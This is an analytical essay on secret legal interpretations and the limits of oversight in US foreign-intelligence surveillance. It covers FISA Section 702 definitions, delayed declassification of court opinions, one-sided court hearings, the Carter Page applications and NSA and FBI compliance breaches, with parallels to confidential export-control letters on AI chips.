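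House members voted on the amendment three days after it was unveiled. According to The Hill's *DOJ courts Senate on warrantless spy bill ahead of looming deadline*, the House Intelligence Committee's majority told them that it closed a loophole for "a specific type of provider." The minority described it as a response to "a very specific (and classified) fact pattern." A barber could not have determined from either description whether the amendment applied to barbershops.

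Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, defended the change but conceded that the wording was a problem. After the law passed, Warner (2024), in *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement*, recorded the committee's understanding that Congress intended the new definition "exclusively" for the type of service in the court case, and that the government meant to approach an "extremely small" number of companies. The Justice Department would give Congress the list in classified form and report every six months on how it used the definition. Warner also promised to narrow the text. He told reporters, in remarks quoted by The Record, that the trouble with drawing a definition broadly and then listing exceptions is that "you're never going to be able to figure out all the possible exceptions."

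The government may well have kept these promises. Before 2024, the public definition was narrow and the government wanted a broader one. Afterwards, the public definition was very broad, but officials said they were following a narrower one that was classified. A business could not tell from the statute whether the government considered it covered, and Goitein pointed out that the Biden administration's pledge does not bind its successors.

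The promised narrowing also relied on legal opinions the public could not read in full. *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified*, by Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, reproduces the proposed text. It would have limited directives under the new definition to any "provider of the type of service at issue in the covered opinions." The bill identified those opinions by their titles and docket numbers, including the redactions, so the word "[REDACTED]" would have appeared several times in an Act of Congress.

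It would still have been an improvement, because a company receiving a directive would have gotten a summary of the service in question. The surveillance court would have received each new directive within seven days and could have set it aside. The company and the court would therefore have known what the law meant, though customers, competitors and the public still would not have.

Negotiators left the narrowing out of the compromise defense bill they released in December 2024, according to the Cato Institute's *Nonexistent FISA Fix* (2024), so it never reached a floor vote as part of that bill. No later narrowing appears to have passed. A Senate bill in the 2026 records of the U.S. Congress would repeal the wider definition. Section 702's lapse in June has not settled the matter, because providers must still obey the directives in force, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the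 warrant dispute* (2026) explains.

### Making the government publish

Congress tried to deal with secret law in the USA Freedom Act of 2015, through a provision that now appears in the U.S. Code as *Declassification of significant decisions, orders, and opinions*. The director of national intelligence must review every ruling by either surveillance court that contains a significant interpretation of law, and publish as much of it as practicable. The director can waive publication to protect national security, but the attorney general must then provide an unclassified summary of the interpretation, as far as security allows.

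Older rulings were harder to get. In October 2016 the ACLU counted 23 significant opinions that were still secret, according to The Intercept's *ACLU Wants Secret Surveillance Laws Made Public* (2016). The Brennan Center estimated from government documents that 25 to 30 significant opinions and orders from 2003 to 2013 remained classified. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain classified opinions and lost. Mackey (2019), in *Court Denies EFF Effort to Obtain Classified Significant Surveillance Court Opinions*, wrote that the decision had "blunted" the 2015 provision.

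The ACLU also argued that the First Amendment gives the public a right to see the surveillance court's opinions, with redactions where the government has compelling reasons. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (ACLU, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear First Amendment Challenge to Secrecy*). That decision leaves the executive branch in charge of releasing rulings about its own powers.

The duty has often worked for newer opinions. The government published the surveillance court's main Section 702 opinion of April 11, 2023, after 101 days, on July 21. The 2022 provider ruling took at least seven months. Congress later set a 180-day limit. The opinion of February 20, 2025, which rejected the plan to use Section 702 against drug trafficking, came out on August 19, exactly 180 days later.

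On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court approved Section 702 collection for another year in an opinion that the public knows about mostly from leaks and hints. The administration told Congress in unclassified talking points that a proposed method for protecting Americans' privacy "could present deficiencies," the Daily Herald reported, and a person familiar with the matter said the problem was an advanced filter that analysts use to sort search results. VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), citing *WIRED*, gave a harsher account, in which analysts could use the filters to pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written justifications or records that the law requires.

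If both accounts are right, the legal question may be whether filtering data that an analyst has already retrieved counts as a new search. That would be a dispute over the meaning of an ordinary word, like the one over "relevant," and a court could explain its answer without naming any targets.

On May 1, the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders, one from each party, asked for the opinion to be released within 15 days so that it would be public before the Senate debated renewing Section 702. It was not released, according to *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. On June 3, Wyden (2026), a Democrat on the committee and a longtime critic of the program, told colleagues that the opinion described "serious abuses." Senators had to read a classified letter in a secure office to learn what they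 were. Outsiders still cannot judge whether "serious abuses" or "could present deficiencies" is the fairer description.

The 180 days ended on September 13. Eleven days later, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the opinion was still secret. The 180 days could arguably run from the start of the declassification review rather than from the ruling, but that would extend the deadline only to October 28 at the latest. The committee leaders' letter described the review as already under way, and October 28 is 180 days after the letter.

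In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by November 6 and the names of the officials responsible for the delay. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on November 24 after getting no response. The opinion was still secret the next day, 253 days after the court issued it, and the government does not appear to have released it since.

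A delay of a few months matters because the opinion is the legal basis for the surveillance that continues after the lapse, and because Congress is deciding whether to renew the program while most people affected by it cannot read what the court found wrong. The 2015 law has no penalty for a missed deadline. It worked as long as officials chose to comply, but they have not published the first prominent opinion they had strong political reasons to withhold.

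### When the interpretation reveals the method

Defenders of secrecy have a serious reply that law cannot always be separated from fact. If the surveillance court had published its provider ruling in full in 2022, foreign spies would have learned that a certain kind of American service was, for the moment, beyond the reach of Section 702, and they could have moved their messages there. Warner called this hole in collection a "critical intelligence gap." Publishing the ruling after Congress had filled the gap would have carried a different risk, since targets could then have avoided the service.

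Officials also said they were trying to disclose what they could. John Wiegmann, then the nominee for top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, told senators that the proposed narrowing would link the definition to the court decision while protecting sources and methods. On this view, the redacted docket numbers were a compromise that set a firm limit for the companies and the court without revealing it to foreign governments.

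The phone-records ruling is a harder case for critics of secret legal interpretations than they sometimes admit. The court could hardly have published its interpretation that all call records were relevant without revealing that the NSA was collecting them.

But this argument for secrecy is weaker than it seems. The government kept the program running for more than two years after it leaked in June 2013, so it evidently still thought the records had some value. Some terrorists may have changed their habits, though outsiders have no good way to measure that. That risk must be weighed against the harm of hiding a practice that affected nearly everyone with a phone. Publishing an interpretation that broad gives a target little to act on, because hardly anyone can avoid the phone network. The case for secrecy is stronger when a ruling concerns one unusual service and a target can easily switch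 to another.

The provider dispute comes closer to that second situation, but newspapers had already printed the supposed secret by the spring of 2024. More than 20 organizations urged the administration to confirm that the new definition was meant for data centers, according to EPIC's *Wired: Secrecy Concerns Mount Over Spy Powers Targeting US Data Centers* (2024). With that confirmation, Congress could have written "data center" instead of a phrase broad enough to cover barber shops. Official secrecy probably protected little by then, and it led Congress to enact a much broader law than anyone said they wanted.

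What must stay secret also changes over time. In July 2023, while Congress was considering whether to renew Section 702, ODNI (2023) declassified the three broad subjects on which the government was using it: foreign governments, counterterrorism, and weapons proliferation. Officials had decided that the public interest justified the disclosure.

Cloud reporting would run into the same problem with its profiles of suspicious customers, because smugglers would read them too. The problem is smaller for interpretations of terms like "customer" or "ultimate parent", which honest companies need in order to comply and which would be of little use to a smuggler.

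### Private letters from the export office

BIS can already make rules that most people cannot read. Several sections of the export regulations let BIS tell an individual company that it needs a license for a particular product, destination or customer. Export lawyers call these notices "is informed" letters. A letter binds the company that receives it, and BIS does not have to publish it or take public comments.

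In August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. Nvidia disclosed this to investors a few days later, and BIS published general rules on advanced chips that October. In April 2025 another notice extended the license requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In May, BIS sent letters to the main makers of chip-design software restricting their sales to China, then withdrew the letters in early July. They restricted a whole industry for about five weeks, and BIS never published the restriction as a rule.

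Such a letter is hardly secret law for the recipient, which can read it and usually tell others. BIS also has good practical reasons to use letters. They let it act within days, before buyers stockpile chips, and stop one suspicious shipment without burdening every exporter. But competitors and customers learn about a letter only if the recipient discloses it. Nvidia had to tell its investors because so much money was at stake, but a privately owned data center in Malaysia might not tell anyone.

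The declassification duty of 2015 would not help here, because it covers only the two surveillance courts, and agencies and their lawyers also interpret the law. Privacy SOS's *Federal court rules in favor of secret law* describes a decision that let the Justice Department withhold a legal memo on the FBI's surveillance powers. Freedom of information laws require agencies to publish their general interpretations, but a series of letters to individual companies can have much the same effect without looking like a general interpretation. But BIS has sometimes published its interpretations for the whole industry, as it did with its 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing.

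Several terms in the cloud rules could be interpreted as broadly as "relevant" was, most likely "robust due diligence." BIS could tell one large operator that its checks are not robust unless it records which programs certain customers run. Other operators might hear of this through their lawyers and start keeping the same records. These records would reveal far more than a name and a chip count, but a customer could read all of § 744.24 and find nothing about them.

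"Indirectly" is nearly as open to interpretation. Providing computing power indirectly to Chinese companies could mean only renting to resellers and shell companies, or it could include renting to a Brazilian software firm with many Chinese clients, in which case the operator would have to ask about its clients' clients. A letter could also affect what an operator "knows." If BIS writes that it suspects a customer of having a Chinese parent company, the operator can no longer easily claim ignorance, even if BIS is wrong and the customer never sees the letter.

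Even the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP could depend on an interpretation the public cannot read. Anyone who knows the number and type of chips can calculate the total, but somebody must first decide whether an operator's data centers are "linked" and count together. BIS could settle that question in a letter to one company.

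## Courts that hear only the government

A secret interpretation of the law may still be sound if somebody has argued against it before a judge. Nobody did so when the surveillance court first approved the bulk collection of phone records. But judges also hear from only one side when they sign search warrants, and few people object to that. The surveillance court differed partly in the scale of what it approved and partly in how little it could check for itself.

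### From an agent's draft to a judge's signature

An application to wiretap a suspected spy usually starts with an FBI agent, who writes down the facts and puts a supporting document for each one in a "Woods file." Justice Department lawyers then draft the application, and the surveillance court's staff attorneys check the draft before a judge gives a preliminary view.

Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, told senators that during this review the staff attorneys often phone the Justice Department with questions. Their written analysis may recommend asking for more facts, shortening the surveillance or requiring special reports on it.

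Any hearing includes at least the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application and a witness from the agency requesting the surveillance. The government may file the application unchanged despite the judge's doubts, and a judge who then refuses it must give written reasons. If the judge approves it, the court keeps the attorney's analysis and the judge's notes for whoever considers a renewal.

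No one speaks for the target at any point, because a spy who knew about the hearing would stop using the phone.

### One approval for a whole program

A judge reviewing a single wiretap request decides whether the facts about one person meet a familiar legal test. A mistake harms that person and the people who call them. Even if no one can challenge the wiretap later, the way a defendant can in a criminal case, the question is narrow and routine for a judge.

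Approving a surveillance program is different from approving surveillance of individual targets. In 2025 the surveillance court issued 278 orders in cases that required probable cause, covering about 606 targets, according to ODNI. It issued only three rulings on Section 702, under which the government had almost 350,000 targets. In those rulings the judges had to decide whether general rules for choosing targets and searching their messages satisfied the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Such questions often have no settled answer, and judges normally depend on opposing lawyers to find the flaws in an argument. The judges also depend on the agency to explain how its systems work.

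A mistake at this level can also last a long time, because the government has no reason to appeal when it wins and nobody else is in the case. By July 2013, 14 different judges had approved the phone-records program a total of 34 times. These reviews were less independent than their number suggests, because each judge after the first began with the government's argument and the earlier approvals, and no lawyer was there to challenge either.

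The court spent more time on programs than on single wiretaps. Walton wrote that the government submitted its phone-records applications more than a week ahead and that staff attorneys and judges examined them more closely. For Section 702, the government usually sent a draft about a month before the final version, and several staff attorneys reviewed it. The extra review probably caught some errors, but the judges still heard only the government's side.

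Donohue traces the problem to a change in the court's job. Until 2001 the court mainly granted warrants, and Congress had designed the one-sided hearings for that work. After 2004 it increasingly interpreted old statutes for new technologies and supervised whole programs, which Congress had not expected in 1978.

### What the approval rate can and cannot show

Critics often call the surveillance court a rubber stamp, and the simplest figures seem to support them. From 1979 through 2012, the court approved nearly 34,000 applications and refused 11. In 2012, the government applied 1,789 times to conduct electronic surveillance. The government withdrew one application, and the court modified 40 and refused none.

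Walton objected that these figures cover only final applications. Suppose the Justice Department sends the court 100 drafts, and the staff attorneys find serious problems in 25 of them. The department rewrites 20 and abandons 5, and the judges sign the remaining 95. The approval rate is 100 percent, just as it would be if the judges had signed all 100 drafts without reading them.

The court began counting substantive changes to the matters submitted to it because the approval rate did not reflect them. From July through September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to such changes in 24.4 percent of matters. The count included changes to the information the government supplied and to the powers the court granted, but not corrections of typing errors.

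This is good evidence that the judges and their staff read the applications, but weaker evidence that they restrained the government, because adding a paragraph of facts can strengthen an application without protecting the target any further. Walton acknowledged that whether a change is substantial and whether the court alone caused it can be a judgment call. He had "every reason to believe" that the three months were typical, but they came right after the Snowden disclosures, when the court was under unusual public pressure. Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, told CIO, a technology magazine, that the figure was "practically useless" without knowing what the court had objected to.

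Later figures suggest that those months were not a fluke. The USA Freedom Act of 2015 requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish how many requests the surveillance court grants, modifies or denies. For 2017 the courts reported 1,614 applications and certifications, of which the surveillance court modified 391, denied 50 in part and denied 26 completely:

(391 + 50 + 26) ÷ 1,614 ≈ 29 percent

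The share for 2018 was about 25 percent. The Justice Department explained in its report for 2025 that it counts final applications while the courts count proposed ones, so their reports can give very different impressions of the same year.

The higher approval rate in ordinary criminal cases also gives the critics little support. According to Walton, judges approved all but five of 13,593 wiretap requests in criminal cases between 2008 and 2012, or 99.96 percent. Prosecutors, like intelligence lawyers, learn what judges will accept and rarely file requests they expect to be denied.

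Even the court's refusals can be misleading. Donohue writes that in 1981 the Reagan administration asked the court to approve a physical search while submitting a memorandum arguing that the court had no power to approve one. The court refused, as the administration expected, which left the president free to claim the power for himself. An approval can also hide a disagreement, as the court's March 2026 renewal of Section 702 did.

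Judge James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the court, has rejected the rubber-stamp label. Law360 reported him saying that when the government wants to watch a suspected spy, he reviews the material and signs without writing an opinion, so there is little to publish. That fairly describes routine cases, and the label is probably wrong for a court that changes a quarter of what it receives. But the court can only question what is in the application, and in the worst failure on record, the FBI had left facts out.

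### The Carter Page applications

Carter Page was a foreign policy adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to wiretap him as a suspected agent of Russia, and the court renewed it three times in 2017. A different judge signed each of the four orders. Prosecutors never charged Page with a crime.

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside the department, reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, seven in the first and ten more in the renewals. Page had been an approved contact of the CIA from 2008 to 2013 and had told the agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI used his Russian contacts as evidence against him without telling the court about his relationship with the CIA.

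The FBI also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Democrats had paid for. In January 2017 agents interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted parts of those reports. The FBI told the court that the source had been truthful and cooperative but did not mention the contradictions. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say Page had not been a CIA source. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

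The inspector general found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had caused the errors, but found the FBI's explanations of them unsatisfactory. The Justice Department later conceded that the last two applications had not established probable cause. The court's presiding judge publicly rebuked the FBI and ordered it to explain how it would make future applications reliable.

Page could have told a judge about his relationship with the CIA if he had known about the application. The judges and their staff could ask questions, but they did not have the FBI's files and had little reason to ask about a relationship nobody had mentioned.

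### Twenty-nine more applications

The inspector general then looked for similar problems in 29 other applications for surveillance of Americans, submitted from eight FBI field offices between October 2014 and September 2019. The first results came out in March 2020. The FBI could not find the Woods files for four of the applications. Auditors compared the other 25 with their files and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all of them, about 20 per application on average.

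By the final report in September 2021, the auditors had counted more than 400 instances in which the FBI did not follow the Woods procedures in the 29 applications. They also found that Woods files were missing or incomplete for at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications the court approved between January 2015 and March 2020.

The department replied that flawed paperwork did not mean the surveillance was improper. A statement can be true even if its supporting document is missing, and the FBI could often find support elsewhere. After their own review, the FBI and the department's lawyers told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications. They judged only four material, meaning relevant to whether probable cause existed, and said none of the 209 undermined the court's orders.

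If that is right, Page's case was much worse than most. But the same department that had written the applications decided which errors were material. The audit of the 29 applications also can't show how often the FBI left out something important, because a Woods file contains support for what an agent wrote and doesn't show what the agent omitted. Omissions were much of the problem in Page's case, and the inspector general found them through a much broader review that included interviewing witnesses and reading a huge number of internal records.

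In *Reimagining Surveillance Law*, Berman placed the Page case in a longer pattern of inaccurate or incomplete submissions. Berman believes that most violations of surveillance rules have been inadvertent, but that a system is not working if people acting in good faith regularly break its rules.

Congress added several safeguards in the 2024 law that renewed Section 702. According to ODNI, applications must include potentially exculpatory information and a certification that they are accurate and complete. For surveillance of an American, the same judge must generally review every extension, which should make it easier to notice facts that change between renewals. Employees who deliberately mislead the court face mandatory discipline. These rules would have covered most of what went wrong with Page, but an agent still has to recognize that a fact helps the target, and no one outside the government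 can point it out.

### The outside lawyers

Before 2015, FISA gave the court no mechanism for inviting outside views, as Walton told the senators. The court still accepted briefs occasionally, and a company could challenge a surveillance directive by refusing to obey it. Yahoo did so in 2007 and lost. Through July 2013, that was the only case in which the court had heard a company contest the substance of a directive.

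The USA Freedom Act created a panel of amici with security clearances. The court must appoint one when a case raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds that an appointment is not appropriate. It may also appoint one in other cases.

At first the court seldom appointed an amicus. The courts' report for 2017 lists no appointments, even though the court reviewed Section 702 that year after serious violations. The report describes three matters in which the court told the government that it was considering appointing one. The government then abandoned the applications or changed them enough that they no longer raised the new legal question. The prospect of an amicus can therefore affect an application even if none is appointed, but outsiders cannot know what the government gave up or whether it tried again later.

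Amici have had mixed results. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, a former Justice Department official, argued that the FBI had too much freedom to search Section 702 data for evidence of ordinary crimes, but the court approved the procedures. The clearest known case in which amici helped change a result began in 2018, when they argued that the FBI was violating a new law by not keeping separate records of its searches for Americans. The court agreed, the government lost its appeal the next year, and the FBI began keeping those records.

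Two later cases depended on the meaning of the word "facility," which in FISA can be a phone line or an email account. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re [Redacted], Non-U.S. Persons*, the amici David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, and Ben Johnson, a former NSA computer scientist, argued for a narrow reading. The court still approved the surveillance, in an opinion the government released in September 2020. The court also appointed an amicus before refusing the FBI's classified technique in January 2025, as ODNI reported. The public summary does not credit the amicus with the result, and the judge might have reached it alone.

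The 2024 law created a presumption that the court will appoint an amicus for the annual Section 702 review, and it lets the court appoint more than one. In 2025 the appointment extended the time for review from 30 days to 60, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2025) issued its decision on the last day. But the law also limits amici in all cases to the issues the court has identified. Goitein objects that this defeats much of their purpose, because a good opponent raises problems that the judge hasn't noticed.

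The law also requires the court to choose, where practicable, people with expertise in both civil liberties and intelligence collection. Goitein argues that this favors former officials, who may share the government's assumptions. This objection seems weaker than the one about the limited issues. Kris and Johnson had both worked for the government and still argued against it. Also, someone who has never seen a collection system may not know which questions to ask.

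Amici also cannot appeal as the government can, so when they lose, a higher court reviews the question only if the court refers it on its own initiative. Amici often lack access to the underlying material as well. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 for an amendment by Mike Lee and Patrick Leahy that addressed both problems by giving amici more documents, including evidence favorable to the target, and letting them ask the court to certify questions for appeal. The bill it was attached to never became law, and a similar amendment failed in 2024.

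Even with these powers, an amicus would not represent the target. An amicus who had read the Page applications could have argued about the meaning of "agent of a foreign power." But without the FBI's files, or a conversation with Page that security rules would have forbidden, the amicus would not have known about the CIA either. An opposing lawyer is better at correcting bad legal reasoning than at finding missing facts, which somebody has to look for in the agency's own records.

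### How Ralls got to see the evidence

The affected party can sometimes be allowed to answer without learning government secrets. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area with restricted airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building. President Obama then ordered the company to sell the projects.

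Ralls had been able to submit information to CFIUS and answer its questions, but the government had not disclosed the evidence it was relying on, so the company had to guess which concerns to address. Ralls sued. A statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, and the trial judge dismissed the case.

In July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision in *Ralls v. CFIUS*. It held that the statute did not clearly bar courts from reviewing whether the procedure had been fair. Due process under the Fifth Amendment required the government to tell Ralls what it intended to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before taking its property.

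The court did not require the government to show Ralls the classified evidence, and it did not decide whether the wind farms were dangerous. The government could have reached the same decision after hearing the company's answer. The parties settled in 2015, and Ralls sold the projects.

A surveillance target could not receive even this much, because notice alone would ruin the surveillance. That reason does not apply to Ralls, which already knew it was losing its wind farms. It applies less to a cloud customer who has been refused chips than to one the government is still secretly investigating.

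The legal protection in *Ralls* is limited, though, because the company was American and already owned the projects. A customer with a signed contract for computing time might have a similar property interest, but one that only hopes to rent chips probably does not. In 1999 the same appeals court held that foreign groups without property or a presence in the United States could not claim due process. A Chinese company refused by a data center in Malaysia may be in that position.

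### The customer's side of a license application

Suppose a startup in Singapore wants to rent 900 H200 chips from a Malaysian data center. That comes to about 14.2 million TPP, above the threshold in the November rule. BIS believes the startup's real parent company is in Shenzhen, perhaps because an investor has the same name as a Chinese executive. The operator applies for a license, and BIS decides in consultation with other agencies. No judge takes part in the decision, and export law allows little judicial review afterwards.

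If BIS plans to refuse an application, its regulations require it to tell the applicant why, as far as national security allows, and to give it 20 days to respond. A wiretap target gets less than this. But the applicant is the data center, while the startup has the shareholder records that could clear up the mistake. An amicus could argue about what the rule means by "indirectly" but could not tell BIS who owns the startup.

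The regulations also let any person "directly and adversely affected" by certain BIS decisions appeal within the agency. The startup might qualify, but it would first have to learn that BIS had made a decision and that the problem was its supposed parent. The operator would like to keep the startup's business, so it could tell the startup and help it respond. But the operator also has other customers and will need licenses again, so it may prefer to rent the chips to someone else rather than argue with BIS.

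## Rules whose breaches only the government can see

When the surveillance court approves a program, it also sets rules on who may search the data and for what reason. The judges don't watch the NSA's or the FBI's computers, so they learn of a breach only if the agency notices it, understands that it broke a rule, and reports it. Even an honest agency can fail to report a breach because it misread the rule or misunderstood its own software.

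A judge at least receives any errors in a wiretap application in writing, but the only trace of a forbidden database search may be an entry in the agency's own logs.

### The alert list

In the phone-records program, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court allowed analysts to start a search only from a number that met its standard of reasonable suspicion. But the NSA also kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and every day its computers compared the list with the newest call records and reported any matches. According to a court order, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list on January 15, 2009, had met the standard. The NSA was checking the other 15,900, or 89 percent, against Americans' phone records without the suspicion that the court required.

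This had gone on for more than two and a half years, since the court first approved the program in May 2006. The court didn't know, because the NSA's reports described the list incorrectly. The NSA first reported in August 2006 that every foreign number on the list had met the standard, and it repeated this in similar form in every later report, up to December 11, 2008. The NSA lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true," but nobody corrected it. The NSA later explained that the reviewers had understood the report's terms differently, and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

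Justice Department lawyers discovered the problem by emailing the NSA to confirm how the alert list worked. They sent the email on January 9, 2009, after attending an NSA briefing that day, according to a memorandum that the U.S. government (2009) filed with the court. The court received notice of the breach six days later.

The NSA explained that some of its staff had apparently believed the rules covered only "archived" records, meaning those already stored in certain databases. Judge Reggie Walton, who later defended the court's record to the Senate, wrote that this reading "strains credulity." It would have let the NSA avoid the rules whenever it liked, because the agency decided when to archive the records.

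In a breach separate from the alert list, 31 analysts searched the phone records over five days in April 2008 using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The analysts didn't know they were searching those records. The NSA retrained them and changed its software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately, but one analyst failed to install the new version. Two others used 280 unchecked numbers between December 2008 and January 2009, despite the training and the new software. The NSA's director then ordered a review of the whole system, which found another tool that had been using unapproved numbers since May 2006.

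These rules were part of the program's legal basis. Walton wrote that a judge would ordinarily have refused to let the government collect so many records about people who were not under investigation. The court had allowed it partly because strict rules would limit the searches, but Walton concluded that those rules had "never functioned effectively."

The order still let the NSA collect the records, because the government insisted that the program was vital, but the agency now needed the court's permission for each search, except in an emergency that threatened someone's life. Walton also asked for evidence that the program was worth continuing. The government had pointed to 275 reports to the FBI and three new preliminary investigations, which did not impress him much. In September 2009 the court again let the NSA decide which numbers met the standard. The public could not read the March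 order until September 2013.

### Messages that arrived in bundles

The next large breach concerned upstream collection, the scanning of internet cables under Section 702. At the time, this collection included messages that merely mentioned a selector, such as a target's email address. Internet services often sent several messages together in one "transaction." When someone opened a webmail inbox, for example, the service might send 20 messages at once. If one of them mentioned a target's address, the NSA received all 20, even if the other 19 were between people in the United States.

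The government explained this to the court in a letter of May 2, 2011, according to Quimbee's *Case Title Redacted*, a study aid for law students. By then the collection had been running for about three years, according to *John Bates' TWO Wiretapping Warnings*, a post on emptywheel, a blog often critical of the NSA. The judges had approved the collection each year, believing it was much narrower than it was.

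Judge John Bates, then the presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, spent the following months trying to find out how many Americans' messages the NSA had collected. The court could not count them itself, so NSA analysts went through a sample of about 50,000 transactions by hand. The blog emptywheel complains that the government agreed to count only a small fraction of the Americans' messages. Even so, according to the court's later summary, the count showed that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of transactions a year that each contained at least one wholly domestic communication. The NSA was probably also collecting tens of thousands of other transactions that included messages to or from people in the United States who had nothing to do with a target.

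It is hard to say how large a share of upstream collection this was. Writers on surveillance used to cite the opinion's totals of more than 250 million internet communications a year, 9 percent of them from upstream collection. Savage (2017), in *Don’t cite the Prism v. Upstream collection numbers*, advised them to stop using the opinion's split between Prism and upstream.

On October 3, 2011, Bates ruled that most Section 702 collection was lawful but that the NSA's handling of these bundles violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, he gave the government 30 days to correct the problem and expressed concern about the accuracy of what it had told the court. This was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted to a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection program.

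The government rewrote its rules, and in November the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that it had corrected the deficiencies. The NSA would now delete upstream data after two years instead of five. Before using a message from a bundle, analysts had to record why they were allowed to use it. The court noted that these records would also give later auditors something to check. In 2012 the NSA deleted the upstream data it had collected under the old rules.

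The correction lasted only a few years. The new rules barred analysts from searching upstream data for information about Americans, but in October 2016 the government told the court that NSA analysts had been doing so anyway. In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a selector. Berman points out that the NSA made this decision itself, after the court had kept renewing the program despite clear signs that the agency could not follow the rules.

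### The FBI's searches for Americans

The FBI can search its share of the Section 702 data for Americans' names, phone numbers and email addresses. In April 2022 the surveillance court described more than 278,000 searches over several years that violated the standard then in force, which required a search to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The government published the opinion almost 13 months later, in ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023).

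Some of the searches were for crime victims. Others were for more than 100 people arrested during the unrest and racial justice protests of 2020, according to PBS's *Court says FBI broke rules when scouring foreign intelligence*. An analyst also ran 13 searches for people suspected of taking part in the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. In another case, an analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign at once, on the theory that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. The Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough foreign ties to justify the search.

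A second opinion, published in July 2023, described improper searches for information about a US senator, a state senator and a state judge. The Record reported that the FBI told the US senator about the search but did not tell the state officials. The Brennan Center also lists journalists, political commentators and a congressional chief of staff among the people agencies searched for without a proper basis.

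Justice Department lawyers found many of these violations by reviewing samples of searches at FBI offices. A sample will miss most individual searches, and if reviewers return to an office only every two years, as Berman notes, a bad habit can go unnoticed for a long time.

One cause was that the FBI's system included Section 702 data in a search unless the employee chose to leave it out. An agent checking a name could therefore search Americans' intercepted messages by accident, much as the 31 NSA analysts had searched phone records in 2008. The FBI reversed the setting in the summer of 2021, so that employees had to choose to include the data. It later began requiring written reasons for searches and a lawyer's approval for large batches.

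In 2023 the surveillance court found that the FBI's compliance rate was above 98 percent after the changes and approved its procedures again, so the searches continued. But even a small error rate can affect many people. An error rate of 2 percent would have meant about 2,400 improper searches among the 119,383 that the FBI reported for 2022.

The FBI also failed to follow a much stricter rule. Between 2018 and 2024, it needed a warrant to read Section 702 data about Americans in some criminal investigations. Goitein testified to the Senate in January 2026 that the FBI had never complied.

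### What brought the numbers down

The number of reported FBI searches for Americans has fallen enormously. ODNI publishes the count each year.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 2,965,000 | Employees had to ask for Section 702 data from the summer on |
| 2022 | 119,383 | The new setting applied all year; lawyers approved large batches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | More training and internal reviews |
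| 2024 | 5,518 | A new law required approval before each search, with few exceptions |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The new law applied all year |

About 1.9 million of the searches in 2021 came from an investigation of foreign cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so the first drop looks larger than it was. Without those searches, the count still fell by almost 90 percent between 2021 and 2022. The change of setting is probably the main reason, since it removed searches that employees had never meant to run.

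The law of April 2024 cannot explain this earlier decline, but it probably explains much of the next one. It also banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. According to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report*, the official explanation for 2024 includes technical and policy controls as well as "individual caution" among employees. The count doesn't show whether cautious agents had only stopped making improper searches or were also avoiding proper ones because the paperwork was a nuisance.

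The counting method also changed, but the table uses the newer method throughout, so the change does not explain the drop from 119,383 searches in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. The newer method counts repeated search terms only once. Under the old method, ODNI reported 204,090 searches for 2022, and comparing that number with the 2024 figure would exaggerate the decline.

A gap in the count is harder to dismiss. Goitein told the Senate that for one of the FBI's methods of searching Section 702 data, the bureau did not obtain the lawyers' approvals or record the reasons that the law required for searches about Americans. The government did not track or audit these searches, so nobody knows how many there were. (The unreleased court opinion of March 2026 reportedly concerns a similar filtering tool.)

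Uncounted searches could explain the whole decline since 2022 only if the FBI ran about 114,000 more of them in 2024 than in 2022, which seems unlikely. Most of the decline is probably real, and changes to the software and the approval process explain it better than a change in counting does. But the reported violation rates also leave out the uncounted searches, and the employees who skipped the approvals may have made more mistakes than their colleagues.

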